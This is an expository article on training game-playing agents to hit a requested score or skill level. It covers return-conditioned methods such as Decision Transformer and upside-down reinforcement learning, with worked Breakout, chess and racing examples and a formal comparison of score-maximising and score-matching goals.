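# Steering a game-playing agent by a target score or a demonstrated skill level

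## What it means to play at a chosen level

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and picks the moves. Researchers usually train such an agent to score as high as it can, and they compare agents by their scores. An agent can also be told how well to play, and then scoring above the requested level is as much a miss as scoring below it. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an agent that follows several kinds of instruction, remarks in its appendix on Atari games that an advanced human player can deliberately control the level of play and reach any score. It adds that people generally take this ability to "control scores" as a mark of higher intelligence than merely "winning the game".

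Cai and colleagues offer no evidence for that ranking, and "any score" has to mean any score within the player's ability. It is easier to accept that people can play below their best on purpose. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one project whose authors recorded themselves imitating three skill levels to train a program that recognises skill. Cai and colleagues also believed that nobody had explored the setting before them. This may be true for agents that read a level from a video, but not for agents that aim at a score, because Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that their paper cites, already took the desired total as an input.

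### Basic terms

Breakout, one of the Atari games in the GROOT-2 experiments, is simple enough to illustrate the terms. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in the air. The player earns points for each brick the ball knocks out of a wall and loses a life for each missed ball. The game ends when the lives run out.

The *state* is everything about the game at one moment that bears on what happens next: where the ball is and which way it is heading, where the paddle is, which bricks remain, how many lives are left. The agent sees less than this. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software on which most Atari research runs, supplies an image of 210 by 160 pixels, and a single image doesn't show the direction of the ball, so agents usually read several recent images together. An *action* is one setting of the joystick. The platform has 18 of them, though Breakout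 needs only a few. The *reward* is the number that the game pays out after an action, here the points for a brick and otherwise zero. An *episode* is one game from the first serve to the last lost ball, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. In Breakout the return is the final score.

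A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The rule is now nearly always a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network plays the game itself, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual aim is to maximize the average return.

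A policy can also learn from a *recorded dataset*, a file of earlier play that holds the screens, actions and rewards at each step. Cai and colleagues took their Atari recordings from the stored experience of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, as it learned each game. For each game, they took ten million steps from early, middle and late stretches of training in a 2:5:3 ratio. The play in the Breakout file therefore ranges from nearly aimless paddle movement to competent play.

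The simplest way to learn from such a file is *behaviour cloning*, the supervised copying of recorded actions. The network learns to predict the action that the player took in each recorded state by minimising $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs, without using the reward. In their survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing*, Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues (2017) note that agents learn good practice quickly this way, but that the result is often brittle. The recordings may lack situations that the agent later meets, and the agent cannot discover strategies that nobody recorded.

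A policy cloned from the whole Breakout file copies the beginner's actions along with the expert's, so the user cannot choose its level of play. Suppose the ball is falling towards the left edge, and the paddle moves to meet it in the late recordings but wanders in the early ones. The clone learns a mixture of the two. To play at a chosen level, a policy needs another input, an instruction $c$ that separates the good runs from the poor ones, which makes the policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$.

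### A number, a clip or a rank

The instruction can be a *target return* $R$, the score the agent should aim for, such as 100 points in Breakout. Whoever sets it must know the game's score scale, since 100 points may be an excellent score in one game and take only a few seconds to earn in another. Cai and colleagues account for these differences by subtracting the mean return $\mu$ of a game's recorded runs and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives $(R-\mu)/\sigma$. They then ask the agent for $-1$, $0$ or $+1$. If the Breakout recordings averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 60 (invented figures), those requests would mean 40, 100 and 160 points. The same standardised targets can be used across games, but the skill level they represent depends on who made the recordings, so $+1$ still means weak play if the recorded play was weak.

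A target return also doesn't specify how the agent should play. An expert could score 40 points without a mistake and then let every remaining ball drop. The final score would match the target exactly, but the play wouldn't look like a beginner's.

A *reference clip*, a short video of someone playing, lets the user show the level they want without knowing any scale. The agent then has to infer from the clip how good the player was, which Cai and colleagues call a significant challenge for current agents. GROOT-2 compresses the clip into a latent code, a vector that its policy uses to choose actions. This works only if the clip reveals the player's skill. The Atari clips in their tests are 128 frames long, and a stretch of Breakout in which the ball is on its way up to the bricks will look much the same whoever is playing. The labels are another source of error, because Cai and colleagues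 cut each recorded run into 128-step pieces and give every piece the return of the whole run, so a clumsy passage from a high-scoring game counts as high-level play.

The level can also be a human rank, which requires a population of people who play one another and a system that turns their wins and losses into ratings. Chess has both. On the free chess site Lichess, a player's rating rises or falls after every game, and it rises more for beating a much stronger opponent than for beating a weak one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Players have separate ratings for fast and slow games, so a rating of 1500 is hard to interpret without the site and the speed. People play Breakout alone, so it has no such ratings unless someone derives them from scores. *Policies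 of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes single models now available for chess and Go that take the player's rank as an input, including Maia-2 and KataGo HumanSL.

### Who wants a set level

The most familiar use is to provide an opponent for a learner. In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) observe that the superhuman board-game agents of the past decade beat everyone, which makes playing them neither enjoyable nor a good way to learn. A learner needs an opponent strong enough to build skill against but not so strong as to be discouraging. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) suggest the same use in games and educational tools. A developer would train one model and raise or lower its target return to create opponents for both beginners and experts.

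An agent can closely match a human opponent's level, at least in chess. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces ALLIE, an agent whose level of play differed by only 49 rating points on average from that of human opponents rated between 1000 and 2600. A close match does not necessarily benefit the player, however. Luo and colleagues, in a review of games that adjust their own difficulty, mention gains in engagement at Electronic Arts but warn that engagement, challenge and perceived fairness are different targets, so improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

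Agents that play at a chosen level can also be used for game testing, though the evidence for this use is less clear than the argument. Justesen and colleagues had already argued that an agent which outplays every human is a bad model of what a human would do in the game. Luo and colleagues add that a score-maximising tester may keep to one safe route and never use the optional mechanics or the ways of recovering from failure. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024) reports that a program that solves the word puzzle Wordle better than the language-model agents did was a poor predictor of which puzzles people find hard.

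In the same study, however, the agents that finished a card game's boss fights with more health left also tracked human difficulty better, so the stronger players were the better testers there. *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2024) reports that an agent for the puzzle game Lily's Garden played worse than people did, yet its performance correlated strongly with theirs. An agent can therefore rank levels by difficulty without matching human skill, as long as it does worse on the levels that people find harder. An adjustable skill level matters more when a studio wants to predict how a particular sort of player will do, for instance how far a beginner will get before giving up.

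Tanaka and colleagues also propose using target returns in agent-based modelling, where researchers study a system by letting many autonomous agents interact. Such models often need agents that don't all perform optimally, and a single policy given different target returns could supply agents of different ability. They also suggest using target returns in animation. If the reward is forward speed, a low target should produce a walking figure and a high target a running one. So far, these uses are motives for the research. The experiments behind their main results use simulated robots and Atari games, and measure how close the achieved return is to the target.

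### Weakened agents and old checkpoints

An obvious shortcut is to build a strong agent and then handicap it, as chess sites have done for years. Lichess offers eight versions of one engine, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead, and this limit produces opponents that ordinary players can beat.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether engines weakened in this way also play like weaker people. They took 10,000 human games from each of nine rating bins, from 1100 to 1900, and removed opening moves and moves made in a hurry, which left about 500,000 positions per bin. They counted how often an engine would have chosen the same move as the human. Fifteen versions of the engine Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the moves, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. The strongest version was generally the best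 predictor of even a fairly weak player's moves.

Old checkpoints, the copies of a network that its developers save during training, did no better at matching a particular skill level. Later copies play better than earlier ones, so together they cover a range of strengths. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight copies of Leela, an engine that learns by playing itself. The best matched 46% of human moves, more than any Stockfish version, but each copy was about equally accurate at every rating. One matched 40% of moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Weakening an engine worsens its results without giving it the habits of weaker players. In contrast, the models they trained on human games from a single rating band matched moves best near that band.

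Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe one of the subtler handicaps, AlphaDDA, which uses the agent's own estimate of who is winning to adjust the amount of search, switch off random parts of the network, or favour worse moves. It needs extensive tuning and many games against the intended opponent or others of equal skill. Their own method looks for moves that lead to the narrowest available win, and on average it came close to even results across seven board games. Both methods aim for a close game rather than a named level, so an agent can keep the score even against a beginner while playing moves that no beginner would find.

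Tanaka and colleagues raise a more practical objection to checkpoints. A saved copy has to play before anyone knows how well it performs, and such trials are often difficult outside a simulator. The alternative of adjusting the reward and retraining for each level multiplies the work. The objection matters little in Breakout, because an emulator can easily run hundreds of games and a developer could label each saved copy with its average score. A policy that takes the level as an input still has the advantage of being one network with a continuous setting, provided that its scores track the requested levels, but checking this also takes trial games. Such a policy does not necessarily play more like a person. GROOT-2 learned Breakout from records of DQN in training, so its examples of low-scoring play come from a half-trained network. To play like a weak human, it would need recordings of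 weak humans.

In 2017, before the current methods for setting an agent's level existed, Justesen and colleagues listed "adjustable performance levels" as an open challenge and observed that almost all deep learning research on games aimed at playing as well as possible. They considered weakening a strong agent only the most basic solution. They also wanted to control reaction speed and long-term planning separately, and to forbid certain tactics so that a designer could test whether a game level is solvable without them. A target return, a clip or a rank doesn't provide such separate control. For example, a Breakout player may score 40 points because of slow reactions or poor aim, and a target of 40 points doesn't specify which.

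## How a target return becomes an instruction the agent can follow

The recordings include every reward, so they can provide the instruction that a cloned policy lacks. For each action in a finished run, a researcher can add up the points that followed and label the action with the total. A policy trained on these labeled actions takes the total as an input, and at play time the user enters the total they want.

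### Labelling recorded play in hindsight

Researchers call this hindsight labelling, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling. It starts from recorded runs, which may come from any player, good or bad. The researcher labels each action with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run, known as the *return-to-go*:

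$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Suppose an agent scored 0, 1, 0 and 4 points in the last four steps of a Breakout game. Each step's label is the total scored from that step to the end, so the labels are 5, 5, 4 and 4. The network receives the recorded state and its label, and learns to predict the recorded action by minimising $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t)$. This is behaviour cloning with the label as an extra input. If that input is left empty, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, as Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) point out in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*.

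The trained network approximates $p(a \mid s, R)$, the probability of an action given the state and the return that followed. Suppose a Breakout dataset contains 50 examples of the same state, in which the ball is falling towards the left edge (all figures here are invented). In 20 of them the player went on to score 40 more points, and in 15 of those 20 the player moved the paddle left. In the other 30 the player scored nothing more, and moved left only 6 times. If the user sets a target of 40 more points, the policy should move left with probability 15/20, or 75%. If the target is zero, the probability is 6/30, or 20%. A network trained to imitate the player without the return as an input would move left 21 times in 50, or 42%, whatever the target.

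The players need not have been aiming for any particular return. A game that someone lost after scoring 5 points is still an example of how to score 5. It shows only that those actions *can* lead to 5 points, because the return counts points from lucky bounces and skilful shots alike. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that policies of this kind fail in environments with a large element of chance.

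### A game with four states

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the method with a small artificial game. From the state $s_0$, the agent can take action $a_1$, which earns 2 points and leads to $s_1$, or action $a_2$, which earns 1 point and ends the game in $s_2$. From $s_1$, the agent can only take action $a_3$, which loses 1 point and ends the game in $s_3$. A game may start in $s_0$ or $s_1$, so only three runs are possible.

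The command in this example has two parts: the return wanted and the *horizon*, the number of steps in which to obtain it. Any stretch of a recorded run can serve as a training example, with its length and its total reward as the label. The run $s_0 \to s_1 \to s_3$ contains three such stretches. Its first step alone pays 2, its last step alone pays $-1$, and the two together pay 1. The run $s_0 \to s_2$ adds one stretch that pays 1, and the run that starts in $s_1$ only repeats the $-1$. Together they give four commands that the agent can follow:

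| Command | Where the agent is | Recorded stretch that fits | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| return 2 in 1 step | $s_0$ | $s_0 \to s_1$ | $a_1$ |
| return 1 in 1 step | $s_0$ | $s_0 \to s_2$ | $a_2$ |
| return 1 in 2 steps | $s_0$ | $s_0 \to s_1 \to s_3$ | $a_1$ |
| return −1 in 1 step | $s_1$ | $s_1 \to s_3$ | $a_3$ |

The command "return 2 in 1 step" gives $a_1$, the only action that earns 2 points immediately. "Return 1 in 1 step" gives $a_2$. "Return 1 in 2 steps" gives $a_1$ again, although $a_1$ earns more than the user wants. The agent then subtracts 2 points from the desired return and one step from the horizon, so the command in $s_1$ is "return −1 in 1 step", for which the table gives $a_3$. This action loses a point, and the agent finishes with the requested total of 1.

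Without the horizon, the second and third rows would both be "return 1 from $s_0$", with different actions. The recorded examples would then support $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally, and a user who wanted exactly 1 point after one step would get 2 points half the time. A request for 2 points would also make no sense, because a return of 2 is possible only if counting stops after the first step. Every complete game from $s_0$ ends with 1 point, since $a_3$ always takes a point back.

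An instruction can omit the horizon if only the final score matters. Both actions from $s_0$ lead to a final score of 1, so choosing between them at random does no harm. Schmidhuber (2019) allows the same omission in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, a companion report on the general principles, for episodes of varying length in which only the total counts. An ordinary request in Breakout therefore needs no horizon, whereas "20 points in the next minute" would need one.

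The horizon also multiplies the training data, because every choice of a first and a last step yields another example. Schmidhuber estimates that one 1,000-step trial yields roughly half a million examples (1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500). Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that run to the end of an episode. This excluded most of the possible examples, but it suited their tasks, which depended on the total reward to the end, and it left the network fewer kinds of command to learn.

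In the four-state game, the agent could look up its action in the table. In a real game, it would have to search the whole file for every command, and it would usually find no stretch with the same state, return and length. A network can generalise from similar cases instead. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of hitting a ball. After a few hits at different strengths, an agent should be able to work out that a higher speed takes more force, even if it has never produced that speed.

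### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Schmidhuber named the method *upside-down reinforcement learning* because it swaps the usual roles of rewards and actions. Conventional agents often learn to predict how much reward an action will bring. Here the reward goes in and the action comes out. The version that Srivastava and colleagues built needs no recordings from other players, because it produces its own in a loop:

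1. Play some episodes with random actions and store them.
2. Train the network on the stored episodes, with hindsight labels.
3. Take the stored episodes with the highest returns. Set the horizon to their average length, and draw the target return at random from between their mean return and one standard deviation above it.
4. Play new episodes under these commands, add them to the store and go back to step 2.

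If the best stored episodes average 120 points with a standard deviation of 30, the next targets lie between 120 and 150. Some attempts will beat the old episodes, partly by chance, and training on those attempts makes even higher targets reasonable. Each new episode is labeled with the return it obtained, so an attempt at 150 that ends at 90 becomes an example of how to score 90.

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with standard algorithms on four tasks, with 20 training runs each. On a lunar-landing game, it did about as well as one standard algorithm, DQN, and worse than another, A2C. It comfortably beat both on a task made with the shooter Doom. It did well on a simulated swimmer but was slow to learn to balance a double pendulum. They then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. The standard algorithms became unstable or very slow,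 or failed, except for one, which worked only under a few settings. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. An opening action receives the same label whether the points arrive along the way or all at the end, so a delay doesn't obscure which openings led to high totals.

The loop is meant to produce high scores, which can interfere with playing at a chosen level. The store keeps only a fixed number of the best episodes, so poor runs disappear as the agent improves. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the final agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns. When they varied the target for one trained lunar-landing agent, its returns still correlated with the targets at about 0.98, but some other agents didn't produce very low scores on request. A developer who wants weak opponents as well as strong ones therefore has a reason to keep the poor runs.

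A network can also learn to largely ignore the command. Srivastava and colleagues first appended the command to the description of the state, but the results varied so much that good settings were extremely difficult to find. They had more success with *fast weights*, where the outputs of some units act as the connection strengths of others. This let the command change how the network processed the state, which made it harder for the network to learn to ignore the command.

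### Returns, states and actions in one sequence

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied hindsight labels to a fixed set of recordings, with no new play during training. Their network is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They wrote each recorded game as one long sequence, to which every step $t$ adds three items in a fixed order: first the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, then the state $s_t$, and last the action $a_t$.

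Each item enters the network as a *token*, a vector of fixed length. A small image-processing network turns the screen into a vector, and simpler layers do the same for the return and the action. All three tokens from one step also carry a code for the step number. The network receives only the most recent $K$ steps, which for Breakout was 30 steps, or 90 tokens. It predicts the action $a_t$ at the position of the state $s_t$, using only the return-to-go and state at that step and everything earlier in the window. The command doesn't specify a horizon, because the return-to-go always counts to the end of the episode.

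During training, the labels come from the recorded future. During play the future hasn't happened yet, so the agent calculates the return-to-go from the target and the past:

$$\hat R_1 = R^{*}, \qquad \hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

where $R^{*}$ is the target return. At any step, the return-to-go is thus the target minus the rewards so far. The two calculations agree on a recorded run, because past and future rewards add up to the run's total. If the target is 12 points in Breakout, the countdown might go as follows, with the uneventful frames left out:

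| Moment | Return-to-go | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | the paddle returns the ball | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | the ball hits a brick | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | the ball hits a brick | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | the ball hits a brick | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | the target is reached | |

The countdown adjusts the command as the game goes on, leaving a small remainder for an agent that scored most of its points early and a large one for an agent that is behind. The game doesn't end when the return-to-go reaches 0 at moment 5, however. The agent may have several lives left, and it has to avoid scoring until they are gone. The only relevant examples are recorded moments after which the player earned nothing more, and many of these probably come from the last seconds of a game. If the ball hits another one-point brick, the return-to-go becomes −1, a label that no Breakout recording contains because the game never takes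 points away.

Negative rewards cause a different problem. An agent that aims for 200 points and loses 30 now needs 230, which may be more than any agent can get. Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem in the lunar-landing game and capped the remaining return at an estimate of the highest achievable score. They also kept the horizon at one step or more.

For their Atari tests, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps of DQN's stored play, 1% of the total. They measured scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional player is 100. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer averaged 267.5, against 138.9 for the same network without the return tokens, though the results varied widely across the three training runs. The return tokens made little difference in Seaquest (2.4 with them, 2.1 without) or Qbert (15.1 with, 17.3 without). When they varied the target return, the returns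 the agent obtained correlated highly with it on every task.

### Whether the transformer is necessary

Training an agent to follow a target return is basically behaviour cloning with a label, and a transformer is a large model for that task. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", replaced the transformer with a network of two fully connected layers. The network's input is the current state with the wanted outcome appended, and it has no record of earlier steps. The paper tested it on simulated walking robots, a robot arm in a kitchen, a four-legged robot in mazes and a set of goal-reaching tasks. In every group of tasks, it was competitive with transformers and with methods that learn to predict rewards, but it was comparatively weak when the recordings came from random play.

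The best networks were generally larger than those commonly used for reinforcement learning or imitation. Emmons and colleagues think this makes sense because a single network has to represent the best policy and the policies for all the other outcomes a user might request. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The network's prediction error on recordings held back from training did not reliably indicate which settings would work best.

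These results seem to conflict with two earlier reports. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that a small network that saw only the current step did worse than their transformer, and Srivastava and colleagues got poor results from appending the command to the state. Careful tuning of network size may explain part of the difference. The tasks differ too. Emmons and colleagues used no Atari games, where agents usually need several recent images, so their work doesn't show that a network without memory is enough for Breakout. They also rank methods by how high they score, which leaves open whether a small network that matches a transformer's best play is as good at hitting a middling target.

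For tasks with rewards, Emmons and colleagues also changed the label. In place of the sum of future rewards they used the average per remaining step:

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H - t + 1} \sum_{k=t}^{H} r_k$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and the steps after an early end count as zero reward. With 100 steps left, a label of 0.5 means 50 more points, and with 500 steps left it means 250. The label therefore describes a rate of scoring, and a user who thinks in final scores has to convert.

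### More than, less than, exactly

A user may want the agent to score more than 40 points rather than exactly 40. Schmidhuber proposed an extra input for this, which switches the instruction from "this much" to "more than this much". Hindsight labelling supplies the training examples without extra play. Schmidhuber suggests labels at a half, three quarters and seven eighths of the reward obtained, so a stretch of play that earned 80 points becomes an example of "more than 40", "more than 60" and "more than 70".

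Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, extended the switch to three settings: "less than", "exactly" and "more than". None of these is "at least", but in a game with whole-number scores, "more than 39" means the same as "at least 40". The researchers paired recorded episodes at random and set the switch by comparing their returns. If one episode earned 3 points and the other earned 5, the action from the second can serve as an example of "more than 3".

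They first tried this on a machine with six levers, where the first lever always gives 1 point, the second 2, and so on up to 6. After training, the agent nearly always pulled lever 4 when given the command "exactly 4". "Less than 4" led mostly to lever 3, the best choice still allowed, and "more than" commands led mostly to lever 6. They then used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each step the pole stays up. "Exactly" commands produced roughly the requested return, falling slightly short at high targets. "More than" commands produced returns only slightly above the target, while "less than" commands produced returns far below it.

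All of these results comply with the commands, but "more than" produced the maximum in one task and barely more than the minimum in the other. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training examples caused the difference. The lever agent kept only its latest 100 episodes, which increasingly had high returns as training went on, whereas the CartPole agent kept every episode. A relative command thus sets a limit on the level of play, and the training data may determine where in the permitted range the agent plays.

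### A separate network for each target

The command can also determine the policy before play begins. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) trained a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs all the weights of another network. Given a target return $c$, the hypernetwork $G$ produces the weights $\theta = G(c)$ of a policy that should score $c$ on average. The policy then plays the game with only the state as input.

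This method applies hindsight labelling to whole policies. It starts with a store of random policies, each labelled with the return it obtained. The hypernetwork learns to reproduce a stored policy's weights from its return, by minimising the squared difference between the generated and stored weights. It then generates new policies, and the method adds random noise to their weights for exploration. Each new policy plays and enters the store under the return it actually earned. The method sorts the store into buckets by return and controls how often training draws from each, so that one common level of play doesn't crowd out the others.

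An earlier system, *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022), needed a second network to estimate how well each generated policy would score. Di Ventura and colleagues dropped this network, and their method came close to the older system on three control tasks. It reached the maximum of 1,000 on balancing a pendulum, though more slowly than the older system. It averaged 300 on a simulated swimmer, where the older system reached 320, and both averaged about 2,070 on a hopping robot. The new method's final returns varied more between training runs on some tasks. As the command changed, the average returns of the generated policies followed it closely across the range.

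If two very different sets of weights earn the same return, minimising the squared difference pulls the hypernetwork towards their average, and the average of two good policies may play badly. Di Ventura and colleagues seldom saw this happen. They suggest that the hypernetwork settles on one arrangement of weights early in training and then makes changes around it.

A generated policy also doesn't receive the return still needed to reach the target as an input. The target affects its weights once, before the first move. A Decision Transformer that scores early can change how it plays for the rest of the game, but a generated policy can do so only if the state shows the score. Its results should therefore match the target more reliably on average over many games than in any single game.

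### Steering a racing car by three returns

All the methods so far use rewards supplied by the game. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, estimated rewards from images of the game instead. They recorded people driving a short track in the racing game Trackmania, collecting about 21 minutes of play (25,000 frames at 20 frames per second) and the keys the players pressed. For every sixth frame, Qwen-3.5, a model that can answer questions about images, estimated the probability that the car was in the middle of the road, that it was moving forward and that it was hitting a barrier. They interpolated the values for the frames in between and used the three probabilities as separate rewards.

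Each reward has its own return, which covers only the next 1.5 seconds:

$$r_j(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{30} 0.99^k \, R_j(t+k)$$

where $R_j(t)$ is the value of reward $j$ at frame $t$. The factor $0.99^k$ gives slightly less weight to later frames. A car that stays in the middle throughout has a return of about 26.8, the highest possible, and a car that stays away from the middle has a return of 0. Because the window moves along with the car, the user can hold the same request for the whole lap or change it at any corner. The network sees the last six frames and key presses along with the three returns wanted, and predicts the key presses for the next two frames.

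The choice of rewards makes this a way to steer style as well as skill. A car in the middle of the road rarely hits a barrier, but it also can't cut the corners for speed, so neither extreme is simply better driving. Schmid and Frosio tested the agent over 100 runs, and used position data from the game itself to check where the car had been:

| Request | Middle of the road | Moving forward | Hitting a barrier |
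|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the middle | 37% | 87% | 11% |
| Stay in the middle | 43% | 87% | 9% |
| None (plain behaviour cloning) | 45% | 87% | 5% |

The car spent more time in the middle when the agent was instructed to keep it there than when it was given the opposite instruction. The authors consider this probably their most important result, but the effect is small. The plain clone, which received no instruction, stayed in the middle more than the agent told to do so and hit barriers about half as often, so adding the instruction as an input seems to have made the driving worse overall.

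The differences between the agents were clear and as expected in the first curve, but they tended to vanish in the second part of the track. Schmid and Frosio attribute this to small errors that build up and take the car into positions the recordings don't cover, where the policy no longer responds properly to the request. They note that an agent that follows requests needs more data than a plain clone, since it has to learn what to do in each situation under each request. They also note that their human drivers weren't told to vary their position on the road. They propose letting the partly trained agent drive, having the image model label the new footage, and training the agent again on the result.

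## Maximising a score, matching a score and imitating runs that had that score

A request for 100 points in Breakout could mean that every game should end near 100 points, or only that the average should be 100. Tanaka and colleagues want to minimise the average gap between the target and the score of each game. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of a Decision Transformer as making the expected return equal a particular value. Hindsight labelling does not directly train for either aim, because training never compares the agent's score with the score the user wanted.

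### Four goals

The *expected return* of a policy $\pi$, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, is its average return over many games. A *maximiser* makes this average as high as possible and has no use for a target:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

A *per-episode matcher* minimises the *expected return error*, the average distance between the target return $R^{*}$ and the return of each game:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|R^{*} - R|\,\big]$$

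An *expectation matcher* only has to get the average right:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = R^{*}$$

A policy either meets this condition or doesn't, so all the policies that meet it are equally acceptable.

An *imitator* acts as the recorded players did in runs that ended with the target return. Bayes' rule gives the formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s, R^{*}) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\; p(R^{*} \mid s, a)}{p(R^{*} \mid s)}$$

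Here $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded players took action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(R^{*} \mid s, a)$ is how often they got the return $R^{*}$ after doing so. The denominator is the same for every action, so $p(a \mid s, R^{*})$ is proportional to $p(a \mid s)\,p(R^{*} \mid s, a)$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the imitator starts from the recorded players' action frequencies but gives more weight to actions that often preceded the requested return.

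We can check the formula on the invented Breakout file with 50 examples of a ball falling to the left. The players moved left in 21 and scored 40 more points in 15 of those, so the product for "left" is 21/50 × 15/21 = 0.30. They did something else in the other 29 and scored 40 more points in 5 of those, so the product for "something else" is 29/50 × 5/29 = 0.10. The probability of moving left is therefore 0.30/0.40 = 75%, which matches the direct count of 15 out of 20 successful runs.

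### A game with one move

The four goals come apart in a game that consists of a single choice between three actions:

| Action | Payout | Average return | Average error if the target is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 or 10, with equal chance | 5 | 5 |
| C | always 10 | 10 | 5 |

With a target of 5, the maximiser takes C because it ignores the target. The per-episode matcher takes A, the only action that never misses the target. The expectation matcher may take A, B or any random mix of the two, because both average 5. It can never take C, because that would pull the average above 5. The imitator takes A because no recorded run with B or C ended with 5 points. This holds however rarely the recorded players chose A, as long as at least one did.

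The per-episode matcher and the imitator make the same choice here for different reasons, but they behave differently when the target is 7. The average errors are then 2 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the per-episode matcher still takes A and ends every game 2 points short. The expectation matcher can take A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, which gives an average score of 7 although no game ends with 7. The imitator has no run that scored 7 to copy, so its formula becomes zero divided by zero, though a trained network would still output some action.

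With a target of 10, the first three agents all take C. The imitator sometimes takes B instead, because half of the runs with B ended with 10 by luck.

The per-episode matcher never needs to pick at random. The error of a random mixture is the weighted average of the errors of its parts, so it can't be lower than the error of the best part. The expectation matcher often has to randomise, as it does for a target of 7. A general inequality connects the two goals:

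$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - R^{*}\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|R - R^{*}|\,\big]$$

If all of an agent's games end close to the target, its average is close too. The reverse doesn't hold, because B has a perfect average but an error of 5 in every game. A small per-episode error is more useful to someone who wants an evenly matched opponent for a single game. A correct average is enough when only the total over many games matters.

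### Matching the target in each game

In a longer game, a per-episode matcher has to take account of the points it already has. Suppose the target is 5 and the last move offers a choice between 5 points and none. The agent should take the 5 points if it has 0 so far and take none if it already has 5, even if everything else in the game is identical. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a number called the *stock* to the state. The stock starts at minus the target and grows with each reward, so when all rewards count equally, it is the return-to-go with the sign reversed. An agent that should collect three apples starts with a stock of −3 and has finished when the stock reaches 0.

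The paper contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which would need a reward function that counts apples and gives a reward only for the third, and a different reward function for every other number of apples. With the stock, the user changes only the starting value.

The agent also has to know more about each action than its average return. A and B in the one-move game both average 5, but only A is any good to a per-episode matcher with a target of 5. The method of Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore estimates the whole distribution of the remaining return, that is, each possible total and its probability. The agent then picks the action with the lowest average distance:

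$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|c + G(s, c, a')|\,\big]$$

where $c$ is the stock and $G(s, c, a')$ is the random remaining return after action $a'$. If the agent has a *world model*, a description of the probabilities of the next states and rewards after each action, it can compute these distributions backwards from the end of the game.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this calculation finds an optimal policy in any game with a maximum length, if it runs for at least as many rounds as the longest game has moves. Ordinary planning gives the maximiser the same guarantee. "Optimal" here means that no other policy has a smaller expected return error, even one that remembers the whole history of the game. The error may still be well above zero, as it is for a target of 7 in the one-move game. The paper cites an earlier proof that, without the stock, planning of this kind can optimise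 only linear and exponential functions of the return. The distance to a target is neither, so the stock is essential to this result.

A per-episode matcher is still a maximiser in a sense, because minimising the error is the same as maximising $-|R^{*} - R|$. If the target is at least as high as any score the game allows, every extra point reduces the error, so the agent plays for the highest average score, just as a score maximiser does.

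Ávila Pires and colleagues also built DηN, a variant of DQN that takes the stock as an additional input. It learns the distributions from its own play and needs no world model. They first tried it on a grid of 16 cells, where one cell gives 2 points and another takes away 1. They asked for eight totals between −8 and 7, and the average error for each was at most 0.15.

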